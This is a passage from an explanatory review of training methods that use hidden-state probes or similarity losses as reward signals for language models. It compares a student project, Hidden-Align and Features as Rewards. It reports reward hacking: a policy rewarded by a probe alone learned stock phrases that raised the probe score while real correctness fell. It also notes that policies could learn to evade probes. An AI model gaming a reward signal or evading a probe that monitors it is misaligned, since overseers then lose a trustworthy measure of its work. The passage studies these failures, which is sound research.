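The reward $r_i$ still comes from the answer checker. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on response $i$, so its contribution to the update averages to zero and training doesn't reward the policy for raising the probe's score. A poor probe could still make individual updates noisier. The students wrote the code for this version but never ran the comparison, so only the mathematical argument supports its safety.

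### Hidden-Align: comparing only verified answers

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, use hidden states without a probe. Their method, Hidden-Align, samples ten responses to a mathematics problem and checks the answers against the reference. It then takes each right response's last-layer hidden state $h_i$ at the token just before the boxed final answer, and adds a loss that pulls those states together:

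$$L = L_{\text{DAPO}} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\cos(h_i, h_j)\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{DAPO}}$ is the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, $P$ is the set of all pairs of correct responses, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. Strictly speaking, the similarity term is an extra loss rather than a reward, and its gradient passes directly through the hidden states of the policy being trained.

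Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was higher than with DAPO alone for all three Qwen3 models, rising from 37.4% to 41.2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 52.0% to 58.2% for the 4B model and from 60.3% to 65.7% for the 14B model.

The answer check limits the harm the similarity term can do. If the policy misreads the price of the pens and answers 24, DAPO penalises that response whenever the group also contains right answers, and the similarity term excludes it. If fewer than two responses are right, the term is absent. Ten matching answers of 24 pounds would get no reward, whereas a majority vote or CoVo would reward them.

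Other failures remain possible. Pen response (d), which reasons to 24 but answers 8, counts as right, so the loss pulls its hidden state towards that of the sound response (a). The loss could also fall if the hidden states of all responses, right and wrong, became more alike. The answer check also doesn't limit how strongly the loss distorts the hidden states, and training diverged when $\lambda$ was 0.01.

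An ablation on the 4B model tests the role of the answer check. On four benchmarks, accuracy was 41.7% with DAPO alone, 49.7% when the loss pulled correct responses together, and 42.6% when it pulled all responses together. But pushing all responses apart gave 45.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation and suggests that results may vary by several points between runs. The gain also shrank to about 2 points when $\lambda$ was halved. The paper reports the best checkpoint for each configuration, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

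### Which differences explain the results?

| Method | Source of the hidden states | How they steer the update | Outside check of correctness during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features as Rewards | Frozen original model | Probe supplies the main reward | No | 58% fewer false claims, with inserted corrections |
| Student project, probe alone | Recent copy of the policy | Probe supplies the whole reward | No | Checker's score fell from 0.57 to 0.32 |
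| Student project, checker × probe | Recent copy of the policy | Probe scales the checker's reward | Yes | No collapse |
| Student project, selection | Recent copy of the policy | Probe picks 4 of 8 responses | Yes | No collapse |
| Student project, baseline | Policy | No effect on the average update | Yes | Not run |
| Hidden-Align | Changing policy | Gradient through the hidden states | Yes | Accuracy up 3.8 to 6.2 points |

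Features as Rewards took its reward from a frozen copy of the model and succeeded, while the student project took its reward from the model as it changed during training and failed. Other differences between the projects could also explain the results. Features as Rewards used Gemma, which is 24 times the size of the students' model, and trained its reward probes on about 628,000 graded attempts. It also used text checks and a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. A frozen copy might still have rewarded the stock phrases in the student project, because that exploit was visible in the text.

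Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe becomes more dangerous as the policy gains more "gradient access" to it, meaning more influence on the update. Their runs can't separate this from a simpler explanation, that removing the answer checker caused the collapse, because both limited versions kept the checker and the version that collapsed removed it. Hidden-Align favours the simpler explanation, because accuracy improved even though it sends gradients straight through the policy's hidden states, the most direct influence in the table. However, its similarity term has a tiny weight, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a correctness probe would still work on the trained model.

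An outside check of the answers seems to matter more for correctness than which copy of the model the probe reads. Features as Rewards is the main evidence against a strict version of this view, because its training improved factual accuracy without such a check. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could still learn to evade the probes with more optimisation.
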